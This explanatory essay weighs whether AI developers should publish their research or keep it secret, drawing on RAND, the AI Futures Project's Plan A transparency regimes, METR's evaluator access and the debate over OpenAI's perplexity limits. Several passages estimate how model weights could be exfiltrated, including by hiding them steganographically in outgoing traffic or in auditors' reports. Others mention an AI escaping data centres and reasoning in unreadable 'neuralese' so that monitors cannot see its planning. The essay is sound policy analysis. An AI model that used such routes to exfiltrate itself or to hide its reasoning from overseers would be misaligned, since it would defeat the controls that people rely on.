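# Disclosing AI Research or Keeping It Secret: Covert Projects versus Poor Regulation

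## What is the dilemma about disclosing AI research?

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, know things about those systems that nobody else does, including how they trained them, which techniques made them cheaper, and what went wrong along the way. A standing question in AI policy is how much of this they should disclose, and to whom. Governments need the information to write rules that fit the technology and to notice when somebody breaks them, and independent researchers need it to check developers' safety claims. But publishing it also helps other people build the same systems, and some of them may do so in secret, out of regulators' reach.

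### What goes into an AI system

Compute, data and algorithms account for most of what a modern AI system can do. Compute is the processing power of specialised chips, often measured in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the power of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Data is the text, images and other material the system learns from. "Algorithm" here loosely covers any technique or design know-how that makes systems better or cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, uses the term "algorithmic insights" and includes a model's architecture, methods for improving it after its main training, and ways of running the finished model at lower cost. Training combines compute, data and algorithms to produce the model's weights, a very long list of numbers. Anyone with the file of weights and enough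 chips to load it can run the model.

Much of the dilemma arises because algorithms can be far smaller than model weights. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fills a terabyte, which nobody can memorise, while an algorithm may fit into a few sentences. Experts at a workshop told the RAND team that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Some algorithms are harder to leak this way, since a complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to guard.

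Stolen weights give a thief a working model at once, while a stolen algorithm is useless until the thief has chips, data and capable engineers. But the algorithm can then improve every model the thief trains. Algorithmic improvements add up quickly. According to figures the RAND team quotes, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a reduction by a factor of nearly three per year (2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8).

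### One discovery, three ways to handle it

Suppose a laboratory finds a training method that reaches the usual performance with a third of the compute. At the rate above, that is about a year of the whole field's progress in algorithms. A three-month training run that used to need 30,000 H100s would now need 10,000. Suppose the method also makes the model do more of its reasoning in internal numbers, which researchers call "neuralese", and less in English, so its developers can no longer read along and catch it planning something harmful. Somebody has to decide whether the saving in compute is worth losing that check.

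If the laboratory publishes the method, everyone learns it at once. University researchers can try it on smaller models and debate how much the unreadable reasoning matters. Competitors can adopt it, or object publicly if they think it reckless, and the regulator can listen to all of them. But a team with 10,000 undeclared chips can also read the paper and use the method to cut its training run from nine months to three.

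If the laboratory shows the method only to a regulator, the hidden team learns nothing for the moment. But the regulator must then judge the method, and the people who understand it best work for the laboratory that wants approval. The regulator could bring in outside experts bound to confidentiality, who would each improve the judgement a little, but every added expert is another person who could pass the method on.

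If the laboratory hides the method, the regulator sees a cheaper product and may never learn of the drawback. Competitors learn nothing directly, but they may discover the same idea themselves or hire someone who knows it. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from the data firm Zeki on departures from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Over twelve months, 60 per cent of the researchers and advanced engineers who left went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Hiding a method may therefore work better against the regulator than against competitors.

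A hidden team and open competitors both gain from a leak, but they pose different problems. A rival project works in the open, so everyone knows it exists and its government can inspect it. The usual example is the Chinese company DeepSeek. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how its V3 and R1 models came close to leading American ones on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the compute, in part through better algorithms. When a rival catches up, the discoverer loses money and its country may lose its lead. A covert project hides from the public and from the parties to any agreement, and runs on undeclared chips. It matters most once states have agreed to limit AI development, because it keeps going while everyone else holds back.

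Keeping research secret risks poor regulation, because the people who make or judge the rules lack the facts. With the new training method, a regulator could ban something harmless or allow something dangerous. It could rely so heavily on the laboratory's own experts that the rule ended up suiting the laboratory. It could write a sensible rule against unreadable reasoning but be unable to tell who breaks it, or an official could use that rule against a company he dislikes and outsiders could not distinguish this from fair enforcement. People who do not oppose regulation also have such worries. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the US government to prepare for a possible slowing of AI research, but they also fear that a political backlash will produce badly reasoned measures, such as broad bans on new data centres, and that a new regulatory apparatus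 could concentrate power in a few companies.

### What to disclose, and to whom

People who argue about "openness" in AI often mean different things by it. They may want companies to disclose their training methods or their accidents, either to the general public or to a handful of inspectors. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) pointed out that openness has no single scale and that developers could decide separately how open to be about each aspect of their work. She distinguished technical information (papers, data, source code) from strategic information (goals, forecasts, timelines). She also reported the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that sharing strategic information probably helps in both the short and the long run, while sharing technical information helps at first but can do harm later by intensifying a race.

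This table uses a finer division to show where the conflict lies. The ratings are rough and apply to a hidden developer that already has chips and engineers.

| Information | Value to an overseer | Value to a hidden developer |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | High: experts can look for dangers in the method itself | High: each one cuts the compute necessary for a given model |
| Weights | High: experts can test the model directly | Very high: the finished model |
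| Capabilities | High: officials learn which dangers to prepare for | Low: mainly a hint about what is achievable |
| Risks and incidents | High: officials learn which safeguards fail | Mostly low, though details of a weakness can help an attacker |
| Pace of progress | High: officials learn how soon they need rules | Low |

Wanting companies to publish everything about capabilities, risks and pace is compatible with wanting them to keep their best algorithms secret. Fist and colleagues come close to holding both views. They ask companies to tell the public how far AI has automated their own research, how they manage the risks and what incidents have occurred. They would also like the general science of AI progress to be published openly again, except for specific breakthroughs that foreign companies lack. They argue that most leading companies in the US and China probably already know the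 industry-wide technical trends.

AI developers need to decide who can see their research separately from what to disclose, because they can be open with one audience and not another. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) described an arrangement for sharing a wide range of information with a small audience. The company, which develops the Claude models, explained that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as compute and training information, is commercially sensitive. It has therefore begun to give staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access like that of its own employees, and METR will publish its conclusions.

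Much of the dispute is over what people with inside access may tell the public. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* (2026), both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, for fear of exposing trade secrets. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic said evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, while it keeps a right to review and sign off on reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it removes secret details but does not seek to approve whole reports, and that evaluators may say when it has made large cuts.

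Sharing information with only a few evaluators has drawbacks, even when the evaluators are good and the companies cooperate. A METR researcher describes them in *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), after running a months-long study of the risk that AI companies lose control of their systems. The team had to justify each question in advance as relevant to that risk, so it could ask whether a model reasoned in neuralese but could not simply ask a company to describe its training in detail. For months, while the companies decided on redactions, only a small group inside METR could discuss the answers. When the group was allowed to talk to other experts, new considerations came up at once. This is one participant's account, and the author has a professional interest in more access, but it does show that giving information to a few qualified people falls well short of sharing it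 with a whole field.

### From open publication to closed laboratories

For a long time, AI companies routinely published their methods. Google researchers described the transformer in a public paper in 2017. In 2020 OpenAI published the architecture, training recipe and data of GPT-3, the forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. In 2022 Google published detailed scaling laws, which relate a model's capability to its compute, data and architecture. Fist and colleagues cite the GPT-3 and scaling-law papers as examples of a norm they would like to restore.

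The leading American companies no longer follow that norm. DeepMind's change is among the better documented. As Nolan recounts, the *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that the laboratory had introduced a stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, so that competitors would not profit from its research. DeepMind answered that it remained committed to publishing. The change may have hurt its recruitment. Its share of research and advanced-engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 per cent in 2022–23 to 18.6 per cent in 2025–26, and Zeki's researchers think that the tighter rules contributed. But rivals were also offering far more money, and DeepMind was turning from open-ended science to products, so the figures cannot isolate the effect of the rules.

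Companies and analysts give security reasons for secrecy as well as commercial ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that theft or leakage of algorithms could save an adversary years of work, though they take no position on which algorithms companies should share. Outsiders can't easily tell the two motives apart, since secrecy protects both profits and national security. Sometimes neither reason fits well. For example, the *Financial Times* also reported that DeepMind's new rules made it harder to publish research that could expose weaknesses in its products. An overseer needs that information far more than a covert project does.

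As of late 2026, frontier companies publish risk reports, evaluation results and documents on how they want their models to behave, and laws require a little of this. But the companies mostly keep secret how they build the models. Fist and colleagues call public disclosure about the science and practice of AI development "minimal". Some developers, including DeepSeek, still publish their methods.

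### Plan A

The most detailed recent case for reversing this trend is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development so that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Each country places its AI chips in data centres that the other can inspect. The group estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), and a covert project could run on the remaining 1.5 per cent. The public would see nearly all frontier research as it happens, or "everything but the model weights", as Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author and former OpenAI researcher, put it in Axios' *First look* (2026).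 Conversations between customers and AI systems would stay private. The group expects algorithms to leak under this plan and accepts it, because poor regulation worries them more than covert projects do. They give something like Plan A a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, according to an interview with Kokotajlo in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026).

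One critic, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement on the forum LessWrong, proposed almost the opposite. Chinese officials and researchers would always be present in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones, but only people with a security clearance could learn advanced methods, and passing them on would be a serious crime. Both plans let the two governments see everything and differ only in what the public can see. Another commenter objected that the two governments can probably build larger and better-informed covert projects than anyone else, and that under the critic's rules both would know of any extremely efficient algorithm and could run it in secret. The critic agreed that this would still be very bad news, but defended the restrictions as a way to gain time.

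## What choices lie between publishing everything and keeping it secret?

The AI Futures Project's transparency plan, a supplement to Plan A, compares four ways to handle frontier research once the United States and China have a deal. Total research transparency makes nearly all of it public at once. Filtered transparency keeps it on a guarded site and releases approved, partly redacted reports. Algorithmic security seals the site, and even the researchers may not leave. The fourth bans AI research that needs large amounts of compute, which leaves little to disclose.

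All four have to meet three requirements. First, each government must be able to verify how the other uses its chips without relying on anyone's word. Second, the weights must be safe even from the other state's spies, because stolen weights would greatly speed up covert projects and make misuse easier. The group doesn't think such a theft would necessarily be fatal, but it expects weight security to become nearly indispensable once AI matches top human experts. Third, the public must keep its access to frontier models, because people learn more about a system by using it than by reading its test results.

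Even algorithmic security differs from ordinary secrecy, because the access requirement would let the public use a model and see what it does without knowing how it was built. One critic of the AI Futures Project praised a related policy on the group's near-term list, which would limit how far companies' internal models can get ahead of the ones they sell.

The table compares the regimes. "Inference" means running a finished model to answer requests.

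| Regime | Who sees the research | What may leave the research site | New training runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone, apart from the weights, much of the training data and a few other items | Almost anything, through a narrow channel; weights go only to inference data centres | Yes |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and US and Chinese auditors on site; the public reads redacted reports | Approved reports, the researchers themselves, and weights bound for inference data centres | Yes |
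| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors confined to the site | Only weights bound for inference data centres | Yes |
| Ban on compute-intensive research | Nobody, as no large-scale research takes place; inspectors check chips and buildings | Nothing new | No |

### How total research transparency would work

Total research transparency has to let outsiders study a model without letting them take it. The plan therefore separates research from serving customers. Inference data centres run approved models for customers, including chatbots, office agents and the software that steers robots. These centres accept any request but release only verified outputs of the model. Research data centres handle training runs and experiments, the work that produces new weights. They are grouped on shared campuses, where each technology company still owns and operates its own buildings. American and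 Chinese auditors use monitoring devices to make sure every company logs what it does there.

The logs go into two databases on the site. An opaque database holds the weights, the activations (the numbers a model computes as it runs), some of the training data and some of the training settings. No human may look into it. *Total research transparency would be nice*, by an author at METR, points out that this includes the companies' own researchers, so the rule would change how they work too. A transparent internal database holds the rest, such as code, prompts and the reasoning that AI systems write out as they work. Only people on the site can read it directly.

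A third, public database records everything that enters or leaves the research site, including what researchers do on the machines and what members of the public ask for. Anyone can request an item from the internal database, and once it is released, everyone can read it.

The training method from the previous section cuts compute by two-thirds but makes the model's reasoning harder to read. Under this regime, its code would enter the internal database on the day the laboratory first ran it. A university researcher abroad could request the code, and a copy would appear in the public database. She could then buy computing time inside the research data centre and test the method on a checkpoint, a saved copy of a half-trained model, without receiving the checkpoint. Or she could pay for an AI system on the site to read thousands of experiments and send her a short report on how much of the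 reasoning had become unreadable. The plan would give her the same access to frontier development as the laboratory's staff.

A covert project could do the same through a front company. It would have to run its experiments in full public view, but it could test ideas on the best hardware in the world and use the results in its secret work. The plan isn't designed to prevent this. Its main protection against algorithm leaks is that companies would discover fewer algorithms and make most of their progress through larger training runs, which need chips that a covert project lacks.

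Outsiders would also see less than the word "total" suggests. Much of the training data stays in the opaque database, and the group has conceded that outsiders could audit that part only with the help of AI systems. This is a considerable gap for anyone worried that a company has trained a hidden loyalty into its model, since the data is one place to look for it.

Customers' conversations would stay private, but only up to a point. The plan sorts uses of AI by risk:

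- AI systems that do AI research run inside the research data centres, under special controls.
- Systems that design robots or chips, or that do research relevant to engineered pandemics, run in inference data centres, which must keep logs of their work.
- Nearly everything else, including ordinary chatbots and legal or medical work, can run without any stored record, but only on models somewhat behind the frontier.

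Guards would physically carry all logs of high-risk work, and some other logs, to the research data centres for safety researchers to study.

### What a megabyte a second lets out

The weights and the published research sit on the same site. To keep the weights from leaking out with the research, the plan limits outgoing information to about one megabyte a second. A continuous auction decides who may use this capacity, and the public database receives a free copy of everything sent out.

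A model with ten trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up 10 terabytes. Transferring it out at one megabyte per second would take about 116 days, while a one-megabyte description of an algorithm would take one second.

| What leaves | Size | Time at 1 megabyte a second |
|---|---|---|
| Description of an algorithm | 1 megabyte | 1 second |
| Training pipeline of 50,000 lines, at 40 bytes a line | 2 megabytes | 2 seconds |
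| One trillion weights at one byte each | 1 terabyte | about 12 days |
| Ten trillion weights at one byte each | 10 terabytes | about 116 days |

The cap therefore slows the theft of weights but doesn't protect algorithms. No cap could protect both and still let readable research out, because a limit that blocked a megabyte of code would also block a megabyte of safety analysis.

Scott Alexander gives a much longer estimate in *Introducing Plan A*, where he writes that AI systems could not escape from the data centres because sending their weights over the network "would take decades". A channel of one megabyte a second carries about 630 terabytes in 20 years. The transfer would take that long only if the weight file were about 60 times larger than the one in the example, or if the thief could use only about a sixtieth of the channel.

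The assumption about the thief's share is the more plausible of the two. To finish in 116 days, a thief would have to win the whole auction for nearly four months without anyone questioning the data. A more careful thief would hide the weights inside ordinary-looking traffic, a technique called steganography. Sending the 10 terabytes would take about 32 years if one byte in a hundred carried hidden data, or a little over three years if one in ten did. Compressing each weight from one byte to half a byte would halve all these times, though it usually makes the model somewhat worse. So "decades" is a fair description of well-hidden theft from a closely watched channel, while 116 days is the figure for the cap alone. Both figures assume that nobody walks out with a storage drive, which is why Alexander mentions searches at the door.

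It is unclear how much hidden data the monitored channels can carry. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement noted that the plan has precise numbers for its checks on compute (99.99 per cent confidence of having verified 99.9 per cent of it) but none for the channels' hidden capacity. The commenter also said that, by the plan's own account, a cheat could conduct secret research through those channels. The commenter thought that researchers could calculate an upper limit on the hidden capacity and that nobody was working on it.

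The weights also leave the research site legitimately whenever a company puts a new model into service, and the cap can't apply to that bulk transfer. It also can't apply to an inference data centre, which has to answer its customers. If a million customers each receive a thousand bytes a second, a gigabyte leaves the data centre every second, and at that rate the 10-terabyte file could leave in under three hours. The weights are then only as safe as the device that checks that outgoing data is really the model's answer to a customer's request.

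One megabyte a second gives the public up to 86 gigabytes a day, far more text than anyone could read, but the raw logs of thousands of AI systems working around the clock could easily exceed it. Much of what outsiders learned about those logs would come from summaries written on the site by other AI systems. In the auction, one bidder pays to bring a document out and everybody else reads it free, so a poorly funded critic may wait for someone else to pay. A rich company could also try to outbid its critics. That would hardly work against a short document, which needs only a second of the channel, but it might delay somebody who wants a terabyte of records.

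### From redacted reports to a sealed site

Under filtered transparency, the researchers and the chips are kept inside a guarded boundary. Information may enter freely. American and Chinese auditors inside see enough to verify the deal and judge whether the work is safe. They write reports on what the newest systems can do and on any design features that matter for safety. Both sides may redact a report and must approve it before it becomes public.

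How open this is depends almost entirely on the redactions. The auditors' report on the new training method could take several forms:

- With almost nothing removed, the report gives the method, the code and the measurements. Outsiders can repeat the work, and so can a covert project. The result is close to total research transparency, although outsiders still can't run experiments on the frontier model.
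- With the method removed but the results left in, the public learns that a new technique saves two-thirds of the compute and makes a certain share of the model's reasoning unreadable. People can debate whether the trade is worth making, but they can't check the measurements or look for a version without the drawback. A covert project learns that a threefold saving exists and is worth looking for.
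- With nearly everything removed, the public learns that auditors from both countries found the model acceptable.

Heavier redactions bring the arrangement closer to algorithmic security, but it never quite gets there because the researchers still go home. The plan predicts that, under filtered transparency, algorithms will leak mainly through people. A researcher who has spent six months on a method can remember its essentials, and no search can detect that.

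Algorithmic security means keeping researchers and auditors on the site and forbidding them to send anything out. People can't be made to forget an algorithm, so the confinement would presumably have to last as long as the secret was worth keeping, which could be years. The plan's reason for confining auditors too is that if they came and went regularly, they would almost certainly report most of the algorithms to their own governments.

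The plan's second reason for silence is that somebody could smuggle encoded weights out in the auditors' reports. The arithmetic above suggests that this is a minor danger as long as the reports stay few and short. If 1% of each one-megabyte report were hidden data, a report could carry 10 kilobytes of it, and smuggling out the 10-terabyte file would take a billion reports. But 10 kilobytes is well over a thousand words, plenty to explain the key idea of a new algorithm. Sealing off the reports therefore makes more sense for protecting algorithms than for protecting weights.

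Even the two governments would not know how the newest systems work. The plan involves "handing off trust" to the auditors inside, because too little information would come out for anyone outside to exercise meaningful oversight. The auditors could presumably still stop a training run, but they could not explain to a minister or a court why. The LessWrong critic's proposal is looser, since it would keep the algorithms secret from the public but not from either government.

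The plan assesses whether each option would protect algorithms at security level 5 (SL5), the top of a scale from RAND, at which a site should withstand the most capable state attackers. Total research transparency obviously fails. The plan rates filtered transparency as partial, depending on the redactions, and gives algorithmic security only a "maybe". The group roughly guesses that about a seventh of algorithmic progress would leak even from the sealed site.

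Outside evaluators already work under a mild version of filtered transparency, which gives some idea of how isolating the stricter versions could be. According to *Total research transparency would be nice*, only one employee knew what was going on in METR's first exercise inside a company, and for three weeks he hid it from his own manager in meetings. A friend of the author compared METR's questionnaires to checking a building's security by asking the owners about unlocked doors, without ever seeing the blueprints. Auditors under filtered transparency would see the blueprints, but they would have to keep what they learned from their outside colleagues, as the employee did from his manager.

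### Stopping the research

The fourth regime bans AI research that needs a lot of compute, which removes most of the problem because it removes most of the research. Governments would enforce the ban by having companies declare their chips and by sending inspectors to look at the buildings. The inspectors would not need digital access to the machines, so checking compliance would not reveal any algorithms, which is an advantage over the other three regimes.

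A ban on research need not take existing models away from the public. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes Plan S, the shutdown scenario that the AI Futures Project wrote as an alternative to Plan A. Existing models keep running, and people can use AI about twice as much as before because the chips once used for training now run models for customers. The ban also covers research into better algorithms. Plan A includes a temporary version of the ban, a pause of about six months in 2029, during which the two countries fit each other's data centres with devices that can detect new training.

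The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, favours a long halt to AI development. The halt would last until researchers had good grounds to believe that they could resume without risking catastrophe, which might take decades. MIRI's research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) distinguishes the halt from an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development on demand. Governments could build the off switch first and decide later whether to use it.

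Under a ban, someone would still have to decide whether to publish the algorithms that companies already knew or keep them secret. The transparency plan marks secrecy as "not applicable" in that case because nobody discovers new algorithms, but this leaves out the existing ones, some of which are known only inside companies. MIRI's agenda counts strong security for algorithms as well as weights among the things that reduce the risks.

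### Delays, exceptions and open weights

The transparency plan opens with the question of who should learn about experiments and how soon, but none of its regimes delays disclosure. Laboratories do delay publication, as with DeepMind's reported six-month embargo on some papers.

Delaying publication forces a covert project to use older methods, which need more compute. If the compute needed for the same result halves every eight months, as it has historically, methods six months out of date need 2^(6/8), or about 1.7, times as much compute as current ones. After a two-year delay, they need eight times as much. Plan A is meant to slow algorithmic progress, which would shrink this effect. With a halving time of two years, a six-month delay would force the covert project to use only about 20 per cent more compute. These estimates assume that the methods stay secret during the delay.

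How much delayed publication weakens public oversight depends on when officials make their decision. Suppose a regulator approves the new training method after two months and the laboratory publishes it after six. Outsiders can then only criticise a decision the regulator has already made, about models that may already be in use. If approval has to wait for publication, outsiders lose nothing, but the laboratory has to wait longer for approval. A delay that ended before each important decision would keep much of the value of openness, although officials would have to know in advance which decisions were important.

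Another option is to sort research by type, as Fist and colleagues do when they make an exception for breakthroughs that foreign companies lack. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (April 2026) reported on a bipartisan bill that would make developers of the largest models disclose certain information about how they train them. According to Hamamoto, the AI Futures Project's tentative ideas for American regulation, published in August 2026, include a rule that companies spend a minimum share of their compute, perhaps 25 per cent, on transparent safety work. The rest of their research could presumably stay private.

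Sorting research into what to publish and what to hold back requires a clear boundary, and AI research doesn't have one. The training method that saves compute and hides the model's reasoning is both a breakthrough that rivals lack and a safety problem the public might want to know about. Whoever decides which breakthroughs to hold back would also need to know what foreign companies have already found. Publishing everything has a similar problem. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that anyone could define "research" precisely enough while every company was trying to get around the definition, and expected companies to shift towards work that is useful only with their own data or hardware.

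The group would partly welcome such a shift. Some advances spread easily, such as a new architecture or a better optimisation method. Huge collections of training tasks, software designed alongside a particular chip, and techniques that work only at enormous scale are harder to spread. The group wants regulators to steer companies towards these kinds of advances. This would influence which algorithms are discovered, unlike the other schemes, which select what gets published.

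The same commenter considered making companies publish their weights instead, since an inspector can more easily check whether a company has released a file than whether it has disclosed all its research. Publishing weights is separate from disclosing research. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), calls a model open if its weights are public and a company transparent if it discloses significant information about its practices. By these definitions, it finds DeepSeek and Meta open but quite opaque. DeepSeek publishes a good deal about its methods, but the institute also looks at other practices, such as energy use.

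The commenter eventually leaned against requiring open weights, because users can easily remove a model's safeguards. The AI Futures Project gives the same reason and adds that removing them takes far less compute than training a new model from published code. People disagree about whether the weights or the data and code are more useful to an honest auditor. One reader of the group's work would rather have the weights, because more of today's techniques for looking inside a model need only the weights.

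Existing open models also make it harder to publish algorithms safely. A commenter in the AI Futures Project's discussion on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical AI safety research, objected that new techniques might make models whose weights are already public dangerously capable. A covert project could then start from one of these models instead of training its own, so its shortage of chips would hold it back less than the plan assumes.

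Another commenter there pointed out that publication is irreversible, and argued for policies that governments can amend later. That favours starting with filtered transparency and loosening the redactions as confidence grows, since a government can still publish withheld material later. But bad rules can also be hard to undo, especially if the companies that benefit from them grow powerful.

The AI Futures Project does not insist on full publication. A reader who found most of Plan A convincing doubted that companies and states would ever accept total research transparency, given the money and power at stake, and suggested publishing some research and releasing some weights to universities and independent researchers. One of the plan's authors replied that total research transparency was the best option and could happen if enough people pushed for it, but that it was not "load bearing" and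 Plan A was compatible with laxer arrangements, such as filtered transparency. The METR researcher would welcome full publication but expects something more limited, built on third-party auditors who work inside the companies.

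## How would publishing AI research improve regulation?

Regulators of frontier AI would have to decide which capabilities are too dangerous to build yet, which algorithms to allow, and which safety research is worth the extra capability that often comes with it. The AI Futures Project's main argument for publication is that it would let more experts advise regulators on these decisions. If companies show their newest research to officials alone, the officials may not discuss it with anybody else. The only experts who know the latest evidence then work for the companies the officials are supposed to regulate.

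Even if those experts are honest, secrecy can make rules too lax or too strict. Take the training method that cuts compute by two-thirds but makes some of a model's reasoning unreadable. Its inventors might truthfully report that people can still read 95 per cent of the reasoning. An official who has never trained a model may not think to ask whether the other 5 per cent comes mostly from the hardest tasks, where hidden planning would matter most, and the company has little reason to bring it up. If the official approves the method, nobody outside can spot the mistake. A suspicious official might instead ban a method that is in fact harmless, and the company couldn't prove its case in public without revealing the method.

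Officials also lack more basic facts. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, describe a workshop on the use of AI to do AI research, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025. If AI systems took over most of this research, progress could speed up sharply inside a company before anyone outside noticed. The participants disagreed about how likely that was, but broadly agreed that it was possible and that governments should prepare. Toner and colleagues list indicators that would show how far the change has gone, including these:

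- how fast training techniques are improving, for example how much less compute a company needs to reach a fixed level of performance
- what the companies' own researchers think AI is doing for their work
- how large and difficult the tasks are that researchers hand over to AI
- how far the models a company uses internally are ahead of the ones it sells

They consider the first two especially valuable and fairly easy to collect. Yet policymakers depend almost entirely on what companies volunteer. Toner and colleagues say this information is patchy because companies have little incentive to collect it, some of it is commercially sensitive, and companies may pick the figures that impress investors. The disclosure laws that legislators had passed by January 2026 did little about these indicators.

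### What each circle of readers can catch

A government could restrict the research to its own officials, share it with rival companies and selected academics, or publish it. Each larger group of readers catches errors that the smaller one tends to miss. The ratings below are rough.

| Error | Officials only | Officials, rivals and academics | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company measures the wrong thing | Only if an official thinks to ask | Probably caught | Probably caught |
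| A company plays down a danger | Sometimes caught | Probably caught, since rivals gain by exposing it | Probably caught |
| The whole industry underrates a danger | Rarely caught | Caught if the academics are independent enough | More likely to be caught |
| A regulator favours or punishes a company unfairly | Not caught | Rivals may notice but can't show the public | Courts, legislators and journalists can check |

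Rivals are useful critics because they understand the technology and want reckless competitors stopped. But they also share an interest in avoiding rules that bind the whole industry, and they may exaggerate a danger to delay a competitor's product. The government picks the academics, so they are no more independent than it is.

If each qualified reader has a 5 per cent chance of noticing a particular flaw, independently of the others, five readers have a 23 per cent chance of catching it (1 − 0.95^5), and fifty have a 92 per cent chance. Thousands more readers can add at most 8 percentage points. On these assumptions, the middle option of sharing research with fifty well-chosen readers provides most of the benefit of full publication while keeping the research fairly private.

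The weak assumption is that the fifty approved experts would miss flaws independently of one another. If they all trained at the same few companies, they may all overlook the same flaws, and adding fifty more people like them won't help. Full publication is therefore most valuable for catching flaws that the approved experts would all miss, and mistakes or abuses by the people who approve them.

One advantage of sharing information only with the government is that companies are more candid. Some workshop participants with government experience told CSET that frontier companies were quite willing to share information informally with agencies. Toner and colleagues warn that a strict legal duty to disclose could give the companies' lawyers more say and stop these conversations. One option they suggest is to give sensitive details to the government and a more general account to the public.

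With two tiers, however, the public has to take the experts' conclusions largely on trust. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew a graph in which the evaluator METR had plotted the capabilities of Anthropic's models, some of them unreleased. METR argued against a single jump in capability as the whole explanation. dprkay found that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate also matched the points quite well. But dprkay had to guess which model one of the points stood for and, as an outsider, could not test this reading, because METR could share almost none of the data behind the graph.

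### Two weeks with OpenAI's loss record

A disclosure by OpenAI in November 2026 gave outsiders more to work with. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. The loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen:

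log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of ln(pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would score zero. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.7 means the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens, since e^0.7 is about 2.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted that the figures showed competitors more clearly where the company stood, but he thought shared safety measures were too urgent to withhold the figures. They came with a proposal for regulation by agreement, in which developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their systems. Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity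 of about 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

Two days later METR published its own analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It fits two straight lines to the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out set of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

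Other outsiders also found the record useful. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took it as rare evidence from a closed laboratory against the idea that pretraining had stopped producing gains. The Don't Worry About the Vase blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the loss had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Apart from one larger model, OpenAI's progress in those years must have come almost entirely from later stages of training.

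They also found several problems with the proposed limits. Davidmanheim objected on the day of publication that different companies' scores aren't comparable, because Anthropic's models cut text into more tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 70. A model that divides the passage into 100 tokens scores 0.70 per token, while one that divides it into 140 scores 0.50 and seems far better. Measuring loss per character would remove this particular difference, but a regulator would first have to know about it.

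A second problem is that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Eight days after the proposal, Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much this would weaken a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same base-model perplexity, capability scores still rose 52 per cent as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75). If the same holds for closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

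On 4 December Anthropic published its own loss curve in reply. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool but listed three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. According to Lorica, Anthropic warned that companies under a cap would rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

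In less than two weeks, a draft rule had received several serious objections, an estimate of its maximum effect and a second company's data. This is probably the best recent evidence that publication can improve regulation, but it isn't proof, because nobody has yet adopted a better rule as a result. A group of rival companies could also have found some of the problems in private, since Anthropic's scientists already knew about the role of reinforcement learning. But Davidmanheim and Ivanov needed no invitation, and a confidential consultation might well have left them out.

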